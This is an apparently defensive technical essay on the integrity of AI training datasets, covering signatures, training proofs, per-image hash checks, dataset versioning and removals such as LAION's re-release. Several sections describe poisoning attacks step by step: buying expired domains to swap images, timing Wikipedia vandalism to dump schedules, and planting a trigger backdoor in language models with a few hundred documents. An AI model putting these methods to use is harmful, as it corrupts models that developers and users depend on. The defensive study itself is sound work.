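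If a curator loses a private key, users can still check old signatures with the public key. But the curator needs a new key to sign the next version, and users need a way to confirm that the new key is genuine without a signature from the old one. This is one reason to publish public keys in several places and to keep a second key offline that can authorise a replacement.

Employees may have their own signing keys. *Sentry* cites the case of an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A curator could require two people to sign every release, much like the older NDSA rule that no one person may have write access to all copies.

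### Proving which data trained the model

A developer could publish a signed, clean corpus and train on a different one. The model's hash wouldn't reveal the switch, because there is no simple way to determine from a finished model what data it was trained on. Training proofs are meant to address this problem by checking the computation that produced the model from the data.

One approach is to repeat part of the training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to train an existing model further. The customer specifies the dataset and settings in advance. The company trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and commits to the saved states by recording their hashes on a blockchain. After the hashes are recorded, the system chooses intervals at random, and a committee of auditors repeats the training for those intervals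 using the declared data.

The auditors can't expect identical results, because different graphics processors round numbers differently. They compare gradients, the values that determine how each training step changes the model, and allow for the small differences that Su and colleagues measured in honest training. No attack succeeded in their tests, which included attempts to tamper with the data. With fixed settings, the system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals.

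The whole process added 14.3% to the computing cost for the language model Qwen3, not counting the initial measurements. That seems affordable for an important model. But the system relies on an honest majority of auditors, who need access to the data, so it would not suit a developer with a secret corpus. Because auditors check only some intervals, the developer also has to pay a deposit, which it loses if they catch it cheating.

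Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data secret because they let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that a fine-tuned model came from a particular starting model and a dataset with a known root hash. Anyone can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds, but creating it takes between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds for each training step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours if the developer computed the proofs one after another.

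Those figures are for fine-tuning that changed only a small add-on to the model. If each step covered 2,048 tokens, proving one pass through the German corpus would take about 60 years at the faster rate, and proving an update to all of the model's weights would take longer still. Many machines could share the work, but they would not reduce the total computing. Akgül and colleagues consider their method practical today for fine-tuning, though their paper's long digressions into topics such as Wi-Fi sensing are a reason for caution. Su and colleagues think that such proofs still require too much computing for routine training of large models.

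## Hash checks for datasets published as lists of web addresses

A publisher can sign a list of five billion image addresses, and mirrors can hold identical copies of it, but neither safeguard covers the images themselves, which are on websites the publisher doesn't control. To extend fixity to the images, the publisher must add a hash of each one to the list, and users must check every download against its hash. This stops an attacker from swapping images, but it also rejects a great many images whose changes are harmless.

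### Buying an old address

Carlini and colleagues described this weakness in 2023 and called the attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later user see different content at the same address. An attacker could change the content by hacking the website, but taking over an expired domain name is easier. A domain's holder only rents it, and if they stop paying, anyone else can register it. The new holder controls every address under that domain, including image addresses that a dataset listed years ago.

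The attacker downloads the public list, finds the domains that have expired, buys some, and puts new images at the old addresses. Every later download of the dataset will include the new images. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can choose useful ones by choosing which domains to buy.

To measure the risk, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Then they worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. These are six of the ten:

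| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01%, or 230,000 images |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10%, or 750,000 images |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05%, or 200,000 images |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08%, or 2,600 images |
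| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17%, or 4,400 images |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61%, or 600 images |

At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. Earlier poisoning attacks often needed no more than that share of a dataset.

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M the day it was released and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of it by buying expired domains for under $1,000. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the data, and some of the first domains had expired before they finished.

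### Who still downloads the images

The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To count these people, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from ordinary visitors and search engines. The researchers therefore counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images, but only 64 met both conditions.

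They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because their method would miss a team that split one download among several machines, and most people who wanted only part of a dataset. People rarely download the billion-image lists in full, but they do use smaller sets drawn from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics, so a poisoned address in the large list can end up in several small ones.

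### Replacing 1,000 images

Carlini and colleagues then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They found 1,000 images that had the word "apple" in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy. They replaced all of them with one unrelated photograph so that a model trained on the data would label that photograph an apple. They did the same for nine other words. In another ten cases, they replaced images that the dataset marked as unsafe with a harmless photograph, so that the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion would block that photograph.

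The model mislabeled six of the first ten photographs, and the filter would have blocked nine of the second ten. Each target used only 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each set of targets cost no more than $1,000.

These results come from a single training run with 20 targets, so the success rates are rough. All 20 attacks were also in the data at once, for a total of 20,000 replaced images. Each attack changed how the model treated one chosen photograph, which is much less than control over the model. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can change a model's behavior without editing captions.

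### The search for real attacks

After an attack of this kind, the domain should have changed owners since the dataset was published, and its images should have changed too. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that showed both changes.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" made exact comparisons for Conceptual Captions 3M because the original images were available. Among domains with more than ten images in the dataset, a similarity comparison found one suspicious domain, which a reseller had bought and which now returned an advertisement in place of every picture. Comparing hashes found two more, but in both cases the registration had lapsed without a change of owner, and the site had re-encoded its images. In LAION-400M, the paper found no domain with both changed images and a new owner.

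This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale by buying domains. It doesn't cover the other eight datasets, or domains with ten or fewer images in Conceptual Captions 3M. An attacker could also have served poisoned images for a few months and put harmless ones back before the researchers looked.

### Checking each image at download

The defence is to publish a baseline hash for every item. When the curator collects an image file x, they compute h = SHA-256(x) and publish h next to the address and caption. Later, the user's software downloads whatever file x′ is now at the address, and keeps it only if SHA-256(x′) = h. This check rejects a changed file whether an attacker bought the domain, hacked the site or altered unencrypted traffic.

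The check takes little storage or computation. Hashes for five billion images take up 160 gigabytes. According to the documentation for *img2dataset*, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, LAION-5B takes up 240 terabytes even after the tool has shrunk the images. One machine running the tool downloads about 1,350 images, or 175 megabytes, per second. In tests of Sentry, the system that authenticates training data as it loads, a processor hashed about twice that much data per second.

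After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, its successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M (where the hashes are optional) and the three parts of LAION-5B. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but few people used them. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each face dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes.

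Three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper's first version, still had no image hashes. DataComp CommonPool, released the same year, has a SHA-256 hash for each of its 12.8 billion images. However, DataComp's instructions for downloading the images, which use a script based on img2dataset, don't mention comparing the images with those hashes.

The default settings of img2dataset matter because the tool made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to check SHA-256 hashes. In version 1.47.0, the tool computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every image by default, but it compares that hash with the publisher's only if the user turns on the check and names the column that holds the published hashes. Someone who runs the basic command therefore gets a baseline for later checks of their own copy, but no evidence that it matches the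 curator's.

The documentation recommends the check to users who "want to be extra safe", but its example uses MD5. A website owner could defeat an MD5 check by creating two pictures with the same hash, supplying one as the original, and later replacing it with the other. SHA-256 hashes are the better choice if the list has them.

The date when the curator computed the hashes also matters. Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its SHA-256 hashes probably come from a later download and would not reveal images that an attacker had replaced before then. For Conceptual Captions 3M, the researchers had the files from 2018. They have published backup hashes for the datasets where they held original or nearly original data. These hashes are useful even if copyright prevents anyone from sharing the images.

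The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked these checks. They said this was because the checks make datasets much smaller.

### What strict checking discards

The researchers compared the 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with what they could download from the same addresses in 2023:

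| State in 2023 | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user who checked hashes strictly would keep a third of the dataset. If images changed or vanished at a steady rate, about a fifth of the remaining images were lost each year, so people who download a dataset soon after its release should lose far fewer.

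The number of changes counted in LAION-400M reached 175 million in the first five months but rose by only 8 million in the next four. Much of the first figure may come from differences in how the two teams processed the images.

Most changes are harmless, such as when a website re-encodes an image to save space, crops or resizes it, or uploads a sharper version. An attacker who spent $1,000 on Conceptual Captions 3M would control about 2,600 images, or about one for every 700 that fail the check. A failed check on a web image is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than one in an archive, where staff expect files to stay the same.

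A user also has to check every image, not just a sample. Sampling works in an archive because unaltered records match their hashes, so a single unexplained mismatch is worth investigating. Here more than half of the surviving images fail the check even without poisoning, and a few hundred poisoned ones wouldn't noticeably change a sample's failure rate.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, tells users to discard any image that fails its hash check. It also tells curators to download the data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. Reviewing each of the 1.8 million changed images in Conceptual Captions 3M for ten seconds would take 5,000 hours, so a dataset a thousand times larger would need an automatic rule.

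A user could accept changed images only from domains whose registration has not lapsed since collection. When Carlini and colleagues searched the larger domains in Conceptual Captions 3M for those with both a changed image and a new registration, they found only three. This rule would recover most of the lost data and still stop the cheapest form of the attack. It would not stop someone who hacks a website or a site owner who poisons their own pictures, so a team that needs strong protection should still insist on exact matches.

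### Gaps and substitutes

If users check for exact hash matches, an attacker who controls a domain can't replace an image but can still take it down. By buying domains selectively, the attacker could reduce the number of pictures of a particular person or product in the downloaded dataset.

Images also go missing for ordinary reasons. By default, img2dataset skips images whose websites send a signal opting out of use by AI developers, and it doesn't retry failed downloads. Two users who check every hash can therefore end up with different sets of authentic images. Each user needs to make a manifest of the images they kept and cite its root hash if they publish results.

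Some teams replace dead links with other addresses from the list, which makes the differences larger. *Theia* describes a downloader that had to collect exactly 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs. Whenever an address failed permanently, the software took another from the 1.7 million remaining. Anyone who runs the same process a year later will encounter different dead links and get a different set of 100,000 images.

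*Public Domain 12M* chooses replacements more carefully, picking from about 25 million spare public-domain images one that is similar to the missing image in content, size and visual quality. It also stores its own copies of the images, which avoids most of this work. It cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013 had since disappeared.

A team that has downloaded and checked a URL-list dataset should keep the files if it can. It can then protect this private snapshot with the scheduled checks and hash trees that archives use for other collections.

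### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short value that stays the same, or nearly the same, when a picture changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Saving the picture again at lower quality might flip one or two of them, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. The user's software accepts an image if only a few bits differ.

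Checking images with a perceptual hash would let users keep many of the 1.8 million changed images in Conceptual Captions 3M. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each image.

However, perceptual hashes are insecure for the same reason they are useful: small changes to a picture have small effects on the hash. An attacker can start with a poisoned image and adjust it little by little until its hash matches the original's. With SHA-256, changing one pixel gives an unrelated hash, so the attacker gets no hint about whether a change brought them closer to the target. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

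*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) studies the same kind of hash as used by Take It Down, a service for removing sexual images of children. The service computes a perceptual hash on the user's own device and sends only the hash to a database, and participating websites check new uploads against it. Someone trying to evade this system only has to alter an image enough that its hash no longer matches the stored one. Someone poisoning a dataset needs a different image that matches an existing hash, which the paper calls a targeted second preimage. The paper lists published attacks of both kinds.

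Another reason for caution is hash inversion, the paper's main subject, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a picture from its perceptual hash. Many publishers release lists of addresses partly because they don't want to distribute private images. Adding perceptual hashes may reveal some of what those images show, even after the owners take them down.

An attacker may not need to swap the picture. If a poisoning method adds a faint pattern to the original image, a perceptual hash will probably miss it, because small differences in an image barely change the hash. A curator could still use perceptual hashes to sort failures, first reviewing the images that now look completely different, such as the reseller's advertisement, but shouldn't treat a perceptual match as proof that an image is safe.

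### Archived pages that keep changing

Archived copies may not help when live websites change too much to check. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reported that an archived page, such as one the Internet Archive captured in 2015, usually doesn't look the same at every visit, although it should, at least when a browser displays it.

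The researchers chose 16,627 archived pages from 17 public web archives and opened each page 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019. Each time, they hashed the page and everything it loaded, such as images and style sheets, and combined the hashes in a hash tree. They left out material they knew would vary, such as the banners archives put at the top of the page.

| Result over 39 visits | Pages | Share |
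|---|---|---|
| Same hash every time | 1,920 | 11.55% |
| More than one hash | 14,707 | 88.45% |
| A different hash every time (included in the row above) | 2,670 | 16.06% |

By the second visit, within two days of the start, about 40% of the pages had already given a different hash.

The most common cause was that a page loaded a different set of files. One page had a script that randomly picked one of three banner photographs, so it had at least three legitimate hashes. Archives also capture the parts of a page at different times. When someone opens the page, the archive's software looks for the stored copy of each part that is closest in time, and that copy can change as the archive gains or loses files.

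Visiting a page could change the archive. When the researchers opened one page that lacked an image, their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, so it appeared on the next visit. Another archive used a service that disguises email addresses to prevent spam. The service disguised them differently each time, so every page with an email address had a new hash at each visit. Software upgrades, moves to new web addresses and ordinary network errors caused other changes.

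The test was strict because the pages loaded an average of 42 other files each, and a change in any of them changed the hash of the whole page. But a user checking a page for tampering needs to cover all of these files, and Aturban and colleagues found that normal changes on this scale can be impossible to tell apart from an attack.

These results don't show that the stored data changed, because the researchers hashed pages after the archives' software had reassembled them for a browser, not the WARC files in which most of the archives keep the original captures. They confirm that ordinary hashing works on WARC files, but they tested the displayed pages because most public archives don't let outsiders download the files. The Internet Archive publishes MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of its WARC files, but outsiders can't check those hashes without the files.

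Anyone can download Common Crawl's WARC files, and a hash of one should match for as long as the file stays the same. The claim in the study's title therefore doesn't apply to a corpus built from those files, though it would apply if the curators had collected text by opening old pages in the Internet Archive's public viewer.

### Which bytes to hash

A hash is useful for a later check only if the user can obtain exactly the same bytes again. For archived pages, this means the curator has to hash the stored record and say which form of it they hashed. Servers often compress pages before sending them, and some crawlers store the compressed version while others store plain text. Aturban and colleagues point out that two captures with identical content can have different hashes for this reason alone.

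The curator should hash each image file exactly as the server sent it. By default, img2dataset shrinks each picture to 256 × 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG. CommonPool's download script also blurs any faces that the curators' software detected, unless the user turns blurring off. The published hash therefore can't verify the saved picture, so the user needs to check the original file against that hash as it arrives and hash the saved version separately.

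Captions and images also need separate treatment. Hong and colleagues explain that CommonPool's curators took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl's stored pages but downloaded the images from the live web. In principle, a user can check a caption against the stored page it came from. The crawl holds no original of the image, so the only baseline is the hash the curators computed when they downloaded it, sometimes years after the page was stored.

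A more thorough solution is to use the hash as the address. In content-addressed systems such as IPFS and BitTorrent, users request a file by its hash instead of its location, and their software can check the file they receive against that hash. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for training software to spot dog droppings, is distributed this way. An attacker gains nothing by taking over an expired domain, because an altered file would have a different address. But somebody has to store the images and have permission to share them, which the publishers of URL-list datasets usually don't.

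## Versions, deletions and silent drift in stored corpora

Training on a stored corpus avoids the changes that happen at live web addresses, but curators change stored corpora too. They fix bugs, add data, and remove records after complaints or legal demands. Most of these changes are improvements, but a team still needs to know which version it trained on and whether anything changed that the curator didn't intend.

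### Four kinds of change

| Change | Result of comparing hashes | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces a file under the same name | Mismatch, if the user has the old hash | The old file, to see what is different |
| The curator runs new filter, deduplication or tokeniser code on the same source | The source matches but the output doesn't | Both versions of the code, and processing that gives the same output every time |
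| The curator removes records for legal or safety reasons | Mismatch | A signed list of the removals |
| Nobody changes the corpus, and it goes out of date | Match | Information from outside the corpus |

The effect of a code change can be hard to judge even when the curator announces it. Hugging Face's page *FineWeb* dates the first version of its large English text dataset, made from Common Crawl, to 21 April 2024. On 31 May the team replaced the data from 11 crawls because of a deduplication bug. In the discussion thread *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*, kimcando asked why the corrected data was larger. A team member replied that the software had mixed up its files between two steps, so it had deleted the right number of documents but not the duplicates it had found. The real duplicates tended to be short, so deleting them instead left more text.

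A document count would have looked right in the faulty version. Hashes would not have helped either, because every intact copy matched for almost six weeks, and rerunning the faulty code would have repeated the mistake. To find a bug like this, somebody has to sample the deleted documents and check that the corpus still contains a copy of each.

No fixity check can detect that a corpus is out of date. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages, of which 767.9 million came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. A corpus frozen in October has none of those pages, and all its hashes still match. The share of new addresses, about 35%, is only a rough guide to how quickly a corpus goes out of date, because it depends on which pages the crawler visits.

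### Loading a dataset by name

Hugging Face hosted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The platform keeps each one in a Git repository, which records every change as a commit, a snapshot with its own hash.

If a user gives only the dataset's name, the software takes the latest commit on the main branch, according to an answer in the forum thread *How exactly does datasets versioning work?* An unchanged script that loaded FineWeb by name in mid-May 2024 and again in mid-June would therefore have received different documents for 11 crawls. The opposite can also happen, as when the person who started the thread uploaded new files but the test software reused old ones saved on their computer.

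A user pins a version by adding a commit hash to the request. A branch name such as "v1.0.0" is a weaker pin because the owner can add commits to the branch. *ScatSpotter* labels its Hugging Face releases with version tags but warns that a tag might not point to the expected data. Git commit hashes normally use SHA-1, so a team worried about attackers should also record SHA-256 hashes of the files.

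Version labels miss most changes. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted about 524,000 changes to models on Hugging Face but only 3,471 declared versions, or one for every 151 changes. The study covered models rather than datasets, and many of the changes may have been trivial, but users can't rely on a name to tell whether the contents have changed.

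Pinning can fail as well. In April 2026, a programmer proposed a fix in Hugging Face's *github issues* for a fault in the software that loads datasets. When the software couldn't reach the site, it ignored the version the user had asked for and loaded whichever saved version had changed most recently. Users who download files one at a time could also end up with a mixture of two versions if the owner updates the main branch halfway through. An answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that the function for downloading a whole repository looks up the commit once and uses it for every file, while the function for single files generally doesn't. Hashing the files after loading them would catch both problems.

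A pinned version can also disappear. Repository owners can irreversibly merge a branch's whole history into one commit. In *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, a Hugging Face employee describes the function as a way for advanced users to reduce the number of commits. The file list for *fineweb-2*, Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb, shows that the maintainers used it on the branch for version 2.1.0. A user who had pinned an earlier commit on that branch might still have its hash but no longer be able to download the data. Anyone who needs to repeat a training run years later should keep their own copy.

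### How often datasets change or vanish

Several surveys have counted missing datasets. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) looked for 143 published collections of software bugs. Of all the datasets surveyed, 76.2% were still available as first released, 11.9% had been updated and 6.6% were no longer available. Some had disappeared along with a university web page, and one team had accidentally lost its data.

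*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that 12.4% of links to recommender-system datasets were dead and another 1.6% led to unofficial mirrors. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) checked 609 datasets for languages with few digital resources and found a working public download link for 356, or 58%. The other 253 include datasets behind a paywall or restricted to certain institutions, so that number overstates how many have disappeared.

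Silent changes are harder to count because detecting them requires the earlier data or its hash. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recounts that researchers had used Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers, for years before anyone noticed that several well-known versions disagreed. A few altered records in a far larger web corpus could easily go unnoticed too.

Datasets can also keep circulating after their creators withdraw them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites research on DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos, and MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of faces. File-sharing sites still offered both after their withdrawal, and researchers used them hundreds of times in the following months. Hosting sites could look for such copies by comparing uploads with saved hashes of withdrawn datasets. Hashes of whole files would find only exact copies, but hashes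 of individual images would also find smaller datasets that reuse those images unchanged.

### The re-release of LAION-5B

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. It said its datasets held more than 5.85 billion entries, and noted that data protection law required the immediate deletion of such material. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 link-caption pairs.

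LAION used fixity hashes to find the illegal links. It had computed them from the dataset's images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could swap images at old addresses. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada later gave it 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. Comparing the lists let LAION identify suspect links without anyone opening them. The comparison would have missed any image that a website had resized or saved again.

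LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. The three sources produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, a total of 2,861, so some links were presumably on more than one list.

The total number of removals is harder to explain. LAION published two filtered versions and reports that filtering removed 65 million pairs from one and 176 million from the stricter one. But the new total is about 323 million below the original 5.85 billion, so even the larger figure accounts for little more than half of the drop. As shares of the whole dataset, both figures match the percentages LAION gives for a subset of two billion links, so they may be estimates. The remaining difference could have a harmless explanation, but a user would need an exact list of changes to account for the missing pairs.

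However, an exact list would have been dangerous here. LAION wanted people with old copies to compare them with the new version and delete anything missing from it. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, the comparison would have produced a directory of suspected abuse images. LAION relied on the tens of millions of other removals to hide those links.

Cleaning the dataset also had no effect on models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel wanted developers to withdraw models that could still produce child abuse images. The company Runway ML had just removed an old version of Stable Diffusion.

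### Removals from Common Crawl

Common Crawl leaves its published files as they are. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its director, Skrenta (2025), wrote that editing a stored WARC file would break its integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl omits the pages from later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received, to alert people who use its data.

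Many publishers are not satisfied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by The Atlantic, which found many articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers still in the archive. File records showed no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported on 9 June that a trade body for American digital publishers had demanded the removal of its members' content from the existing datasets. A separate entry in the opt-out list covers more than 900 news websites.

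Removing a page would change the file's hash, as Skrenta says. But archival definitions of fixity allow documented, authorised changes, so Common Crawl could release a new version of the file with a new hash and a note of the reason. The stronger objection is that somebody would have to rewrite the affected files and their indexes across the whole archive, and anyone who had cited the old files could no longer get them.

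Published hashes could settle part of the dispute. If a WARC file from 2020 still has its original hash, every page in it is still there. A matching hash would be better evidence than a modification date, which can change when someone copies the file. A changed hash would not prove that Common Crawl had deleted a particular article, so the publisher would still have to look for it.

The Stack is a large dataset of computer code. The project behind it, BigCode, describes on its page *The Stack* a plan to release an update every three months without the code whose owners have objected. Under the terms in Hugging Face's *The Stack*, users agree to update their copies to the latest version the maintainers allow. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the newest edition also removes such code in later releases. These removal rules protect owners better than Common Crawl's policy does, but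 a researcher who follows the terms can't keep an old version to repeat an experiment exactly.

### A change list for three withdrawn records

Suppose version 1 of a corpus has a billion records and root hash A. Three people ask the curator to withdraw their records. The curator removes the three records, builds a new hash tree from the rest, and gets root hash B. No one can tell from the two hashes alone whether the curator removed three records or rewrote half the corpus.

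The curator therefore signs a change list. It contains both root hashes, the number of records in each version, and the position and leaf hash of each withdrawn record in version 1. It also gives the date and a general reason, such as "privacy request". An auditor who has only version 2 can check the list:

1. The auditor verifies the signature and confirms from a transparency log that A was the published root hash of version 1.
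2. They hash the records in version 2, build the tree and compare its root with B.
3. They put the three leaf hashes back at the listed positions, rebuild the tree and compare its root with A.

If both roots match, the versions differ only by those three records. If someone also altered a fourth record, the last step gives a root other than A. The auditor does not need to see the withdrawn content. The check works only if the leaves cover permanent identifiers rather than row numbers.

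The list stays small even for large removals. Leaf hashes for 65 million withdrawn pairs would take about 2 gigabytes. Someone who has version 1 can use the list to delete the withdrawn records and check the result against B, without downloading the corpus again.

Listing the positions of deleted records tells anyone with version 1 exactly which records to look at, which was LAION's problem. Leaving out the positions would not solve this, because anyone with both versions can compare them. The risk may be acceptable for ordinary privacy requests, but for links to illegal material the curator may have to hide the removals among many harmless ones, as LAION did, and lose good data.

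### Deleting the content and keeping the hash

The three leaf hashes stay in the change list after the records have gone. For a long article this reveals little, though someone with a copy could hash it and confirm that it had been in the corpus. Short personal data is much less safe. If a withdrawn record contains only a name and a date of birth, a stranger who knows the name and the format can find the date by hashing the record with each possible date until one matches the leaf. A century has about 36,500 dates, and an ordinary computer can try them all in well under a second.

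To prevent this, the curator adds a secret random value, s, to each record and computes the leaf as H(s ‖ record). If s is 32 bytes long, the stranger would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of s for every date. While the record is in the corpus, the curator distributes s with it so that users can check the leaf. When the record is withdrawn, the curator deletes both the record and s. Each record needs its own random value, because a shared one would remain available with the surviving records. Together, the random values take up as much space as the leaf hashes.

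This protects the record only from people who never had version 1, since anyone who kept a copy still has both the record and s. The curator also has to add the random values from the start, because nobody can withdraw an unprotected hash once it is public. In the European Union, the curator would still need to check whether data protection law treats the remaining hash as personal data.

The random values also prevent comparison with other lists of hashes. LAION could match its dataset against lists of known abuse images only because both sides had hashed the images in the same way. To run such checks, a curator would need to keep a second, private list of ordinary hashes and delete a record's entry whenever that record is withdrawn.

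Restoring an old backup after a disk failure brings back the three records, and every hash matches version 1. The restoration software should therefore compare the result with B. BigCode guards against a similar problem by storing approved removal requests, so that the same code doesn't get into a later version of The Stack.

### Alarms in a corpus that changes every month

If a curator lawfully removes records every month, comparing the new files with last month's hashes will raise an alarm every time, and staff will soon learn to ignore it. The software should instead compare each copy with the root hash of the version named on its label. That hash never changes, even when the curator publishes a new version, so any mismatch means damage, tampering or the wrong version.

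When a new version arrives, the software should also compare it with the previous one and report only the differences that the signed change list does not explain. Suppose the curator removes 50,000 records in a month and an intruder alters 250 others. A plain comparison gives 50,250 differences, which nobody is likely to read. With the listed removals excluded, the software reports 250, and the team should not train on the new version until the curator has explained them.

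An attacker could try to get changes onto the list itself. False removal requests could strip a corpus of accurate pages about a company or a medicine, so the curator should look for clusters of requests about one subject. Additions and corrections need closer review because they can bring in poisoned text. FineWeb's release of 31 January 2025 removed certain domains after a legal notice and added about 400 billion tokens from documents that earlier processing had missed. A user could check the removals against a list of domains, but the new text would need as much scrutiny as a new dataset.

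## Poison collected before the first hash, and the defences against it

Text can already be poisoned when it reaches the curator. If an attacker changes a clean record x into a poisoned record x* before the curator computes the baseline hash, the baseline is H(x*), and every later check recomputes H(x*) and passes. Checking more often or using a stronger hash function won't reveal the change, because the curator never had x.

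### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

A published hash can expose an image swapped on an expired domain, but not a Wikipedia article that someone vandalised just before a dump. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning. Moderators often undo bad edits within minutes, so an edit made at a random time rarely ends up in a dump. To succeed reliably, the attacker has to predict when the dump software will copy the page.

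In 2022, when the researchers studied English Wikipedia, its dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each copied its own block of articles in order of ID number. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time of each dump as it happened, and the programs worked at almost the same pace every time. If a program reached an article five hours into one dump, it would reach it about five hours into the next:

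t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ and t₀′ are the start times of the next and previous dumps, and t and t′ are the times when the program copies the article.

Wikimedia didn't publish t′, the time when the program copied each article, so the researchers worked it out from the public record of edits. If a dump includes an article's 14:00 edit but not its 16:00 edit, the program copied the article between those times. Many articles go days without an edit, so the researchers also used edits to neighbouring articles in the queue. The program must have reached an article after any included edit to an earlier article, and before any missing edit to a later one. The researchers fitted a straight line through these intervals to estimate the copying times, with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Their predictions for the next dump were mostly accurate to within about 30 minutes.

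They then examined 18 months of edits to see how long bad edits lasted. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. An attacker has to edit early enough to be included in the dump, but late enough that someone is unlikely to reverse the edit first. The researchers estimated that attackers with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Across 35 other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many smaller Wikipedias were easier targets because their dumps were shorter and more predictable.

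Nobody made a malicious edit to test these figures. The researchers chose the best timing with hindsight, which raises the estimates. But they also assumed the least favourable copying time for each article and only one attempt, which lowers them. The 6.5% is best read as an attacker's chance of success per edit. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, so one person could not poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia at once.

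The timings also predate a new export system. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to release new exports, deprecate some of the old dumps and publish both once a month. The new exports come from internal database tables, one of which Wikimedia Phabricator describes as updated daily, so an attacker can learn little about them from the 2022 copying order. However, the old system still produces a widely used file of current articles, and in January its developers had no plan to stop producing it. The old prediction method might still work on that file.

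### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiments of this kind up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In this case the trigger made the model write gibberish.

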